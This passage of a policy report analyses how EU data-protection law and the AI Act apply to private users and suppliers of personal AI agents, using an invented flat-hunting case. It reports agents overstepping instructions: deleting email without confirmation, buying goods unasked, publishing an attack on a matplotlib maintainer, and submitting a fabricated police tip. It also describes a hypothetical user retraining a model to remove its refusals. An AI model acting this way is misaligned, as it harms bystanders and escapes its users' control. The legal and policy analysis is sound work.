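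Sweden's authority, IMY, is more lenient toward that wearer than Luxembourg's, the CNPD. IMY's *Smart glasses* says that the rules are the same as for a phone camera, that filming in public is usually lawful, and that the GDPR may apply once the wearer shares a video with a wider audience. CNPD's *Smart glasses* says that filming passers-by in a public space goes beyond a personal context and is likely to make the GDPR apply.

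Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, has gone furthest. According to Noerr, he announced at the end of July that he intended to ban the use of Meta's glasses in public. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports only that he said an outright ban could be possible. On 10 September his office published a 53-page report on the glasses. His staff had taken a pair apart and concluded that people nearby often cannot see the recording light. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) quotes their legal conclusion that, with rare exceptions, wearers may not record anyone outside their close family and friends, because people who do not notice a recording cannot give informed consent.

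Other German bodies have reached different conclusions. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency, which can ban recording devices disguised as everyday objects, considers the light on smart glasses visible enough and sees no basis for a ban at present. Hamburg's parliament backed a narrower ban, covering only public transport, swimming pools and saunas, according to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*. Five EU governments, including France's and Germany's, have since asked for a coordinated European position. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen expressed confidence in the existing rules.

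PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) sets out two of the Hamburg office's arguments that would extend to agents. The office argues that the exemption does not cover processing that foreseeably disadvantages third parties, such as covert recording. A landlord is even less likely to notice an agent compiling a file than a passer-by is to notice the glasses' dim light.

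The office also argues that if Meta may use the recordings to train its AI models, the wearer loses the exemption entirely and becomes a joint controller with Meta, because the data then also serve a company's purpose. By the same reasoning, Ana's exemption could depend on whether her model's supplier trains on the text her agent sends, which she may never have checked. Running an open-weight model on her own computer would avoid the problem. Courts need not follow the Hamburg office, and it would be odd if two people who did the same thing to the same landlords had different duties because of a setting in a supplier's account.

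### The Greenwich Yacht Club ruling

In July 2026 the High Court in London applied the United Kingdom's version of the exemption to a dispute about mooring fees. A member of the Greenwich Yacht Club had accused its former commodore of paying a preferential rate for his barge, although an independent investigation had found the allegation unfounded. The member repeated it in the members' WhatsApp group, on a Facebook feed and on a public website. The former commodore sued him for harassment, breach of confidence, misuse of private information and breach of the UK GDPR.

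Mrs Justice Hill rejected all but the data protection claim, and she split that one according to where the words had appeared. Posts in groups "entirely internal to the private members of the Club" were exempt, as quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out*. The website was not exempt, because of *Lindqvist*. 5 Essex Chambers' *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026) notes that the site was an amateur one with a handful of visitors, but the exemption depended on how many people could read it.

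The ruling helps Ana more than the Hamburg report does. The member kept the exemption even though he had made an unfounded allegation about a named person to a closed audience. Ana's agent also made an unfounded allegation about a named person, but to a single recipient. However, the club's members already socialized together, while the landlords are strangers to Ana. 5 Essex Chambers contrast the case with the earlier *Harrison v Cameron*, in which someone lost the exemption by passing a recording to business contacts, which made the sharing commercial. A landlord's lawyer might cite *Harrison*, though Ana has no business of her own.

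### What authorities and researchers say about agents

In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority issued a warning about OpenClaw that was mainly about security. The authority also pointed out that individual users are responsible under the GDPR. That reminder makes sense only if the authority expects at least some home users to fall outside the exemption, but it did not specify which ones.

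*AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) reviews research on privacy assistants, AI programs that help people manage how others use their data. It treats people who run such an assistant at home as likely controllers. A privacy assistant works mostly with its own user's data, so if running one can make someone a controller, the argument is stronger for someone whose agent collects data about 60 strangers.

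### The flat-hunting example under the tests

Ana's agent published nothing, so none of its acts lose the exemption under *Lindqvist* or *Buivids*. The landlords have to rely on *Ryneš* and *Jehovan todistajat* to argue that the agent reached beyond her private setting.

That argument probably fails for the 60 enquiries. They are correspondence, which recital 18 of the GDPR lists as an example of private activity, and the landlords had invited them by advertising, whereas nobody had invited the preachers in Finland. Only the number of messages is unusual, and none of the four rulings depended on a number. The deposit and the bargaining over furniture are probably exempt too, since each involves a few details about someone Ana is dealing with over her own home.

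It is harder to decide whether the exemption covers the accusation of fraud. The accusation gave one stranger damaging information about another, and the Hamburg office would regard the harm as foreseeable. But under the High Court's reasoning, a message to one person stays exempt even if it is untrue. Defamation law applies either way, so the GDPR would mainly help the accused landlord find out what the agent has stored and have it corrected.

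The tests do not clearly settle whether the exemption covers the file. It contains names and addresses with notes, it is on Ana's computer, nobody else has read it, and she needs it for one private decision. Recital 18 exempts "the holding of addresses" without setting a maximum. The landlords can reply that Ryneš's recordings were also stored on one man's hard disk, and that the preachers lost the exemption for notes they took mainly for their own use. They can add that most people in an address book gave their details to its owner, whereas Ana's agent used other sources to collect reviews and reports of court cases about people who have never heard of her.

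If the web counts as a public space, an agent that reads 60 landlords' pages is directed outwards much as the camera was. But so is anyone who looks up a future landlord and saves a note about him, so the exemption would cover little of what people do online, even though recital 18 mentions "online activity" in a private context. A court could avoid that result by considering the activity as a whole, including its scale and how far it intrudes on others. Noerr accept both factors, even though they want the exemption to depend on purpose. Ana would then find the reports of old court cases hardest to defend and the addresses easiest.

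### Where a narrower exemption could stop

The most developed proposal predates the GDPR. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party suggested that authorities ask five questions about a private person's processing:

- Do the data reach an indefinite number of people?
- Do they concern people with whom the person has no personal relationship?
- Do the scale and frequency suggest a professional activity?
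- Are several people acting together in an organised way?
- Could the processing harm others, for instance by intruding on their privacy?

No single answer was meant to be decisive. The GDPR does not include these questions, but they suit agents rather well. Ana's file concerns strangers and could harm them, and its scale is closer to a letting agency's than to a tenant's. But she published nothing and acted alone.

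A legislator who wanted a simpler rule could choose a single condition that ends the exemption. Every condition in the table except publication is partly or wholly a reconstruction that extends existing arguments and has no known advocate in this form.

| Condition that ends the exemption | Support | Effect on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to an indefinite audience | Already the law, according to the CJEU and the EDPB | None |
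| Many strangers affected | The Working Party and Noerr treat scale as one factor; a fixed number is a reconstruction | Her enquiries and her file lose the exemption |
| Sensitive data about strangers | Reconstruction, from the extra protection the GDPR gives such data | Any criminal convictions in the file lose it |
| Acts that the user has not approved | Reconstruction, from the GDPR's limits on automated decisions | Everything the agent did overnight loses it |

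Software could easily apply a fixed limit on how many strangers an agent reaches, but any figure would be arbitrary, and the count is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the exemption ended once an agent had contacted, or compiled data about, 25 strangers in a month. It would still cover a list of wedding guests or a search for a plumber that reached five firms. If 200 flat-hunters' agents each stopped at 25 landlords to stay exempt, the 60 landlords would receive an average of 83 messages each instead of 200, and would spend under three hours reading them instead of nearly seven. But an agent that assembles a detailed file on one former partner does more damage than one that asks 60 landlords about a flat.

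A condition based on sensitive data would be more likely to cover the former partner. The GDPR already gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion, sexual orientation and criminal convictions. The condition could not apply to everyone the user knows, because a woman whose agent tracks her father's medicines would then need a legal ground for doing so. Limiting it to strangers would avoid this problem but leave out the former partner, so the law would have to define carefully which relationships the condition covers.

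The approval condition addresses what is new about agents. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can object when an organisation makes important decisions about them solely by automated means, and a similar idea could apply at home. If Ana had had to approve each message, she might have noticed the accusation of fraud, but she might also have approved all 60 without reading them. Used alone, the condition would also cover trivial cases, such as a refrigerator that orders milk.

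A combined rule avoids the worst of these results. The exemption could end when, without its user's review, an agent deals with many strangers or compiles sensitive data about anyone outside the user's household and close family. Most home use would stay exempt, including the plumber and refrigerator cases, but Ana's search would not.

Narrowing the AI Act's personal-use exemption in the same way would do little to help the landlords. Most of the duties the Act places on deployers apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select applicants, and an agent that looks for a flat is not one.

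### A lighter set of duties

The Working Party's idea of lighter duties suggests that ending the exemption need not give a private person every duty that a company has. The duties for users of agents could be limited to disclosure, correction and stopping on request. This list is the report's own reconstruction, but each duty resembles one that controllers already have under the GDPR.

Disclosure would take Ana almost no effort. When a controller collects data about people from other sources in order to write to them, the GDPR requires it to tell them so no later than in its first message. Her agent could add two sentences to each enquiry, saying that an AI agent is writing for a private person and that it has kept notes from public pages. Disclosure would not help people whom an agent investigates but never contacts, who probably include the former partner.

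Correction would let a landlord object that the fraud case in the newspaper concerned another man with the same name. He could do so only if he knew what the file contained, so Ana's agent would have to tell him on request. To protect her privacy, this duty could cover only what the agent has compiled about him from outside sources, not her own messages, such as the chat with her sister. The tenant with a record of a landlord's threats would still need an exception. An agent could answer most requests without involving its user, but it would have to check who was asking, or a stranger could get the file by posing as the landlord.

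A duty to stop on request is the simplest for the recipient to use and the easiest to verify, but it requires the agent to keep a list of people it must not contact. The congregations in Finland kept such a list, and the Court counted it against them, so a law that imposed this duty would also have to permit the list.

The law could also make these duties a condition of keeping the exemption. A user would remain exempt as long as their agent disclosed itself, corrected its errors and stopped when asked, but would become an ordinary controller after ignoring repeated requests. Authorities could then reject most complaints at once, because complainants would first have to show that a request had gone unanswered.

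### The objection that ordinary people would face full GDPR duties

The GDPR has no lighter set of obligations for private individuals who fall outside the exemption. The EDPB confirms that a wearer of smart glasses in that position must comply with all of the regulation's obligations, and the same would apply to Ana. Until legislators change this, a court that narrows the exemption to protect the landlords also makes Ana responsible for answering access requests, establishing legal grounds and carrying out impact assessments, as described earlier.

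In a 2021 opinion, Michal Bobek, then an Advocate General at the CJEU, imagined someone in a pub who repeats to friends an unflattering remark about a neighbour that he has just read in an email. Bobek suggested that this person might well be a controller, and warned that people would disregard a law that reached so far. Agents make his example more pressing, because they process nearly everything their users say about others.

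Supporters of a narrower exemption can reply that losing it does not make an activity unlawful. According to the CJEU's press release on *Ryneš*, *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014), the law takes account of a homeowner's legitimate interest in protecting his property, health and family. Even the Hamburg office accepts that a visually impaired person's interest in using smart glasses may outweigh a bystander's objection, depending on the case, according to PPC Land. Ana could argue that her need for a home justifies a list of addresses and the tenants' reviews. That argument would not cover any criminal convictions in the file, because the stricter rule in Article 10 applies to those.

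Penalties can also be proportionate. In *Lindqvist*, the Court told national judges to weigh all the circumstances, including how long the breach had lasted. The GDPR's preamble suggests a reprimand instead of a fine where a fine would burden an individual disproportionately. Judges can filter out trivial claims too. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) reports that Mrs Justice Hill refused the defendant's request to dismiss the claim about the yacht club website, but took the provisional view that pursuing it alone would be an abuse of process because so little was at stake.

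This reply is persuasive about punishment but less so about everyday compliance. A person who will probably never be fined still has to find out what the law requires, and a careful user would do more work than a careless one for no benefit. The lighter duties answer the objection better, but they need legislation. EU governments were already backing changes to the GDPR in October 2026. The changes Soares describes would make it easier for companies to train AI models on personal data.

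Ana can fulfill even light duties only if her agent is able to carry them out. She cannot correct an entry in her file because she does not know the file exists, and she cannot identify herself in messages she never sees. The agent's software would have to announce itself, keep the compiled data separate from her private messages and maintain the list of people who have asked it to stop. Few users could add these functions themselves.

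## The case for exempting the user and regulating the supplier

Even light duties for users depend on functions that only an agent's makers can build, so the third option leaves Ana exempt and regulates her agent's suppliers instead.

Supporters can argue that suppliers know more than users about how an agent behaves and have more control over it. Ana cannot tell whether her agent is prone to inventing accusations, because she sees only her own searches. A supplier can test for this by running the same instruction thousands of times before release. It also chooses the default settings, such as whether the agent asks before writing to a stranger, how many messages it may send in an hour and how long it keeps its notes. One update can change a default for every user without any authority having to inspect people's homes.

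However, users still choose the goal. Someone who tells an agent to find out everything about a former partner cannot blame a default setting. Under this option, only ordinary harassment and privacy law would apply to that person, so the option suits accidents like Ana's better than deliberate harm. It also works only if there is an identifiable supplier that the law can bind.

### When a supplier shares control

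Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for private processing, but the recital does not make a supplier a controller or processor. A developer who publishes a program and never handles the data may be neither. Recital 78 only encourages such developers to consider data protection when they design their products.

A supplier can become a controller by sharing the decisions about why and how to process data. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, trace how the CJEU set a low threshold for this in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), *Jehovan todistajat* and *Fashion ID* (2019). In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, an organisation that ran a Facebook fan page shared control with Facebook because creating the page enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices. In *Fashion ID*, an online clothes shop shared control because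 it had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook.

Under these rulings and the EDPB's guidelines, a court would examine a supplier's role in roughly this order:

1. It would ask whether the supplier influences the processing for a purpose of its own. In *Fashion ID*, the shop wanted publicity and Facebook wanted the data, and the Court treated these as compatible economic interests.
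2. It would ask whether the supplier's decisions and the user's complement each other, so that the processing could not happen without both. The two need not have agreed on anything.
3. It would identify the stages the supplier helps to decide. The clothes shop shared control over collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, but not over what Facebook did with them afterwards.
4. It would disregard whether the supplier can see the data, and it would give actual roles more weight than the labels in a contract.

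Joint controllers may not be equally responsible, but people can exercise their rights against any of them. Each can also be liable for all the damage and then recover the others' shares from them. The household exemption protects only the private person, so a supplier that shares control with Ana should still be bound by the law when she is exempt. None of the three rulings addressed this, because the other controllers were organisations or preachers who were not exempt.

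In the flat-hunting example, the model's supplier receives text about the landlords. If it trains its models on that text, it is using the text for its own purpose and is a controller for that use. If it only returns answers, it looks more like a processor acting for Ana. A processor must keep the data secure but does not have to answer the landlords' requests for access or correction, which must go to a controller. So if the supplier is only a processor and Ana is exempt, the landlords have nobody to send those requests to.

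Even a supplier that is a controller could only partly help the landlords. It could not correct the file on Ana's computer. To find a landlord's data, it might have to search its customers' conversations for his name, and it could withhold anything whose disclosure would infringe Ana's rights. Regulating the supplier therefore does more to prevent harm than to restore the rights the landlords lose through the exemption.

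### Voice assistants and smart homes

Van Mil and Quintais apply the tests to Google Assistant in three invented scenarios. When Alice asks the assistant a question at home, Google alone is the controller. When she asks for a song on Spotify, Google and Spotify probably share control over collecting her request and passing it on, and each is responsible for its own later use of it. When her room-mate Bob asks for a different song, Alice becomes a joint controller of his data because she set up the device and left it listening. She can probably rely on the household exemption, but Google and Spotify remain controllers.

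The exemption would probably not cover Alice if the assistant ran on her phone while she was out and picked up bystanders' voices. Ana's agent is more like the phone assistant than the loudspeaker at home, because it collects data about people outside her household.

Van Mil and Quintais think the law's problem starts before the exemption, with who counts as a controller. Alice cannot explain to Bob what Google does with his voice, and she probably cannot give him all his data. They endorse legal scholar Michèle Finck's proposal for a minimum level of control, under which someone who merely chooses a service, and so enables another party's processing, would not be a controller. The customer of a fully hosted assistant would often fall below that level. Ana would probably be above it, because she installed the software, picked a model and gave the agent access to her accounts. Finck's test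 would relieve the users who have the least control, but people who run agents locally would still need the exemption.

Local processing also makes it harder to hold the supplier responsible. Chen, Edwards and colleagues, in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?*, studied two British research projects that keep data at home. Databox stores and analyses a person's data on a device in the house. DADA monitors network traffic from household devices for signs of an attack. The developers of such systems may never see the data, but they decide how the data are structured and what the system can do with them. Under the CJEU's rulings, they could still be joint controllers, which would require them to give people access to data they cannot reach themselves.

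Chen and colleagues argue that the GDPR's choice between full responsibility and none does not suit such systems. They propose separate duties for four kinds of control. Developers of the overall system have schematic control, because they decide how its parts exchange data. Device makers have input control over what the system collects. App and driver developers have interpretative control, because their code turns data into decisions. Users have operational control, because they decide which functions to switch on.

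The scheme fits Ana's agent fairly well. The maintainers of the agent software would have to keep her private messages separate from the landlords' data, and the developer of a plug-in that searches property sites would have to stop it collecting more than it needs. Ana would be responsible for what she switched on and for the goal she set. Chen and colleagues call their categories preliminary, and no law uses them. The GDPR instead requires joint controllers to agree among themselves how to divide their responsibilities, which would be very difficult for the scattered contributors to an open-source project.

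Heavy duties could also backfire. Chen and colleagues warn that developers and users may abandon tools that keep data at home if the tools bring legal burdens, which would leave more data with large companies. For personal agents, this would both protect and expose third parties, because a hosted supplier can stop a harmful message but also receives the file on the landlords.

### British, Spanish and French views on agents

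The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to supporting this option. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, argues that making end users solely responsible for an agent's governance "would not be universally applicable or suitable". Members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to set up and update the necessary controls, or to deal with problems when an agent works too fast for them to follow. In the ICO's view, suppliers should therefore govern their systems well before selling them and make sure the systems suit their customers.

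This argument allows that users can sometimes be responsible. The ICO notes that a person can set a spending limit above which the agent must ask, and that whoever deploys an agent still decides how much risk to accept. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes layers of protection, starting with the supplier, then the organisation using the agent, then the individual user. A private household has no such organisation, so more depends on the supplier. Inside Privacy points out that the January report is expressly neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations.

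The ICO warns that people other than the user may suffer loss or harm when an agent misreads an instruction, and that the harm may last longer because nobody is watching. It also uses the term "invisible processing" for when people do not know that someone is handling their data, which is the landlords' position. However, its legal advice is for organisations.

Spain's authority, the AEPD, deals with roles in more detail. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published in February, classifies outside services by what they receive and do:

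- A service that supplies only non-personal information, such as opening hours, and cannot link the request to a user has no role under data protection law.
- A service that receives personal data in order to carry out part of the controller's task is a processor, as is a company that provides the whole agent and handles such data for the controller.
- Reuse of the data for the service's own ends, such as retraining a model, needs separate justification, and the controller must watch for it.

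When an agent runs entirely locally, the AEPD sees no further question of responsibility to analyse. A company that runs such an agent therefore remains responsible, but when a person runs one at home, the only party who could be responsible is exempt. The AEPD does not address this result because its guidance expressly excludes domestic use, although it adds that such use may also raise compliance issues.

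When organisations use agents, the AEPD looks closely at the effects on outsiders. It warns that an agent with access to email can expose data about people who have nothing to do with the task, and that research agents, which can read hundreds of websites on their own, may compile exhaustive reports on individuals without a legal basis. Ana's agent did much the same on a smaller scale. A letting agency that ran the same search would have to follow all of this advice.

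The French note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), comes from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), an advisory council on AI and digital policy. It accepts that someone must always be identifiable as the controller, but finds that agents make this person or company harder to identify because several agents and outside services may take part in a decision. A person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it went or whom to ask about it. The council urges the EDPB to write recommendations for companies that develop or deploy agents.

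The note is mostly about users losing control of their own data. It has little on third parties and nothing on the household exemption, but several of its proposals would protect third parties as well as users. CIANum suggests that an agent's memory should expire after a set time, that the user should approve risky actions in advance, and that the agent should record which data and services it used for each task. If the memory expired after a month, the file on the landlords would be deleted too. Suppliers could make all three measures the default, with user approval needed for any message that makes an allegation about a named person.

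### AI Act duties that survive the user's exemption

The AI Act already takes this approach in part. Its personal-use exemption removes only the duties of deployers. It leaves in place the duties of providers, the Act's term for those who develop AI systems or models and release them under their own name.

The most relevant provision is Article 50(1), which requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It was not obvious to the landlords, who received WhatsApp messages from Ana's own account. The provider of her agent could argue that the system is intended to interact with Ana, who knows what it is, and merely helps her write to others. That argument is plausible for a program that drafts a letter, but much less plausible for one that chooses the recipients, sends the messages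 and answers the replies while its user sleeps.

Article 50(1) governs how a system is designed, and a private user has no matching duty to keep the notice switched on. If Ana deleted it from her messages, she would not breach the AI Act. The duty to disclose deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, audio or video of people, places or events) falls only on deployers, a category that excludes private users. If Ana's agent sent a landlord a message in a cloned voice, that rule would not require anyone to tell the landlord the voice was fake, though the agent's provider might still have to ensure that the landlord knew an AI was calling.

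| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from | Does it survive a private user's exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way | Provider | 2 August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market | Yes |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | No |
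| Document general-purpose models and, for the most powerful, reduce systemic risks | Model provider | 2 August 2025 for new models | Yes |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Yes for providers, but a flat-hunting agent is not high-risk |

The last row matters most for harm to third parties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive duties, for deployers and others alike, apply only to high-risk systems, and agents are not necessarily high-risk. Nannini and colleagues likewise list Article 50 as the Act's main trigger for ordinary customer-service and research agents.

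The Act therefore does not require the supplier of an ordinary personal agent to show, before release, that the agent will not defame, harass or secretly investigate people. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but these are large-scale dangers and do not include harms such as a single false accusation against a landlord. Nannini and colleagues recommend that companies first list every external action an agent takes and everyone it affects. Requiring suppliers of personal agents to make that list and test for the harms those actions could cause would partly close this gap.

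Disclosure alone would have helped the landlords very little. Those who received an enquiry could have chosen whether to reply to an AI. But the landlord who was falsely accused was never sent the accusation, and labelling it as AI-written would not have corrected it.

### An altered model at home

This option is hardest to apply when someone combines free agent software with an open-weight model and alters the model at home. Suppose Ana's neighbour Marek, also invented, retrains the model in such an agent so that it no longer refuses to write abusive messages, adds a plug-in that looks up people's home addresses, and uses the agent against a former business partner in a purely private quarrel. Four parties could count as the supplier.

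The model's developer is the easiest to find. It has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but the AI Act excuses developers of freely licensed open models from much of the required documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but neither helps Marek's target. The developer also did not make the version that writes the abuse. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Marek's home computer uses a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer remains the model's only provider even though it had no control over the modification.

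The maintainers of the agent software fit the definition of provider better, because they designed the system that acts. The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems subject to Article 50. The maintainers would therefore still have a duty under Article 50 to build in a notice for the people an agent contacts. However, they may not be providers if they give the software away outside any commercial activity. They could also argue that the software contains no model and becomes an AI system only when a user adds one. If a court accepted either point, they would have no duty under Article 50. They would probably not be controllers under the GDPR either, since they receive none of the data and have no purpose of their own in processing it.

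The plug-in's author wrote only one component. A tool that looks up addresses has many harmless uses, and its author does not know what Marek does with it. The author would be a controller only if they ran the lookup service and decided what it does with the data. If the plug-in just runs on Marek's machine, it is hard to see what duty its author would have.

On a literal reading of the AI Act, someone like Marek who builds an agent at home could be its provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, and putting into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The personal-use exemption would not help Marek, because it covers only deployers' obligations. He would then have to design his agent so that it tells people they are dealing with an AI.

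Marek could object that he has released nothing under any name and only assembled other people's parts. A court might also hesitate to treat every hobbyist as a manufacturer. But the literal reading is partly sensible, because someone who removes a safeguard has taken over the supplier's decision and knows more about the result than anyone else. A law that exempted ordinary users could therefore withdraw the exemption from those who disable safeguards that protect third parties. It would have to define these safeguards narrowly, because people also alter models to improve translation or make them run on a small computer.

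Gardhouse and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as a problem of many hands, in which responsibility is fragmented among the several parties that develop and deploy an agent. Requiring each party to inform the next does not solve this problem when the last one ignores the information. Product liability and the American bills on developers' liability might give Marek's target someone to sue, but they do not identify anyone who could have stopped the agent.

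### The services a home agent still needs

Supporters can reply that few people will do what Marek did, and that most home agents still depend on companies the law can reach. This is plausible because the usual OpenClaw installation uses a hosted model, but that does not establish what share of users have this setup. The share is hard to measure because OpenClaw sends its foundation almost no usage data by default, and a company that counts requests to its own models cannot detect agents that never send it requests.

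Even Marek's agent needs a messaging or email service to reach strangers, and a bank or payment firm to spend money. A messaging service could cap how many strangers a new or automated account may contact in a day, whatever model writes the messages. This would reduce bulk enquiries like those from the 200 flat-hunters' agents.

The services control some of Ana's acts much better than others. WhatsApp could have slowed the 60 enquiries, and her bank could have held the deposit until she confirmed it. The accusation was a single message to one person, so a cap on the number of messages would not have caught it, and WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages between private accounts. The websites that the agent visited could have noticed unusually fast reading, but none of them saw the whole file. Only the model's supplier could have detected the accusation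 and the file, the two acts that could hurt a landlord most. If the model runs at home, there is no such supplier, so nobody but Ana can stop them.

Strict duties on hosted suppliers could push users towards running models at home. To catch a false accusation, a supplier would have to examine what Ana's agent writes, and the same check would cover her messages to her sister or her doctor. Some users would accept this, but others, including those with the most to hide, would switch to a local model. Duties that need no monitoring, such as approval steps, message limits and notes that expire, would intrude less and give honest users little reason to leave. These features would also work in locally run software as long as the user left them on.

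## What personal agents have done to third parties

The choice among the three answers depends partly on how often and how badly personal agents harm people other than their users. Ordinary law is probably enough if agents rarely do more than waste a stranger's time, but lawmakers have a reason to put duties on users or suppliers if agents regularly defame people or compile files on them.

Many of the best-known agent failures hurt only the user. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A year earlier Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. Yue and Fowler had both chosen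 to use an agent, and the shop was paid. Their cases show that agents overstep instructions, which should worry outsiders too, but they are of little help in assessing an exemption that concerns other people's rights.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The best-documented harm to a third party involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account linked to an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make the library slightly faster. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that the proposal answered an issue labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

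The post ran to about 1,100 words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes it as complaining that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and alleging "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he rejected the code because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set this task aside for a beginner to learn from. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the particular machine, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

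The agent's user came forward anonymously some days later. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the user says the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog often about its work. Most of the user's messages to it were five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on its code, the user usually told it to respond without asking first. The user denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the user told it to act more professionally, then left it running for days.

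OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character in a text file called the "soul" document. This agent's copy contained instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone. The default version of the file invites the agent to edit it, so nobody knows how much of the final text the user wrote.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the user directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's code proposal, attack and later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other too fast for a person to have researched and written them. However, the user is anonymous, could have invented the statement, and was able to send the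 agent instructions throughout. Shambaugh is judging his own case, though he also presents the evidence against his preferred explanation.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its attack on him without his account of events. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed to him quotations that an AI tool had made up.

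Shambaugh got some redress, all of it voluntary. The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Ars Technica withdrew its article and admitted the fabrication. Shambaugh asked the user to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive. He mentions no lawsuit or compensation in his posts.

A narrower household exemption would not have helped him. The agent's post was public, and since *Lindqvist* the exemption has not covered publication to an indefinite audience. If EU law applied to the agent's user, it would already treat them as a controller. A defamation claim would be uncertain, because a word like "gatekeeping" is probably an opinion.

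The case gives more support to regulating suppliers. If OpenClaw had required approval by default before an agent published anything about a named person, the user would at least have seen the post first. But this user had told the agent not to ask, and had switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything the agent did. They would therefore probably have turned off the approval step.

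### Dating profiles, unwanted messages and scraping

In a milder case, a 21-year-old student and startup founder in California named Luo wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do. He told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms (Taipei Times, 2026). The agent also joined MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their users, wrote a dating profile for him and began screening possible matches. Luo was looking for love but had not asked for this, and The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) quotes him saying that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am". The strangers whose profiles his agent screened, or their agents, had at least joined a site meant for that purpose.

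The news agency AFP found a clearer victim on the same site, a model whose photos had been taken from the internet without her consent and used in one of the site's most popular profiles. Like the attack on Shambaugh, the profile was public, so its maker could not have relied on the household exemption. Her quickest remedy would be to have the site take the profile down, because she would not need to find out who made it. This fits the supplier option.

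It is less clear that an agent chose those photos. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. But an AI system generated that summary from press coverage, and AFP had found only that the profile existed. Incident counts from such a database will include some that agents may not have caused.

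The best-known case of unwanted messages involves Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina whom Bloomberg interviewed in February 2026. He set up OpenClaw to send him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and spammed other contacts at random. The messages were a nuisance on the scale of Ana's enquiries, but without her reason for writing. The recipients would have had little use for a right of access to Boyd's data. A limit on automated messages, set by the agent's software or the messaging service, would have stopped the messages after the first few.

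There is no comparably documented case of home agents scraping large amounts of personal data. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, since the people whose data was scraped would rarely learn of it.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, invented a police tip during an automated test by the company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The test had the model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

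Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The department called the delay unacceptable.

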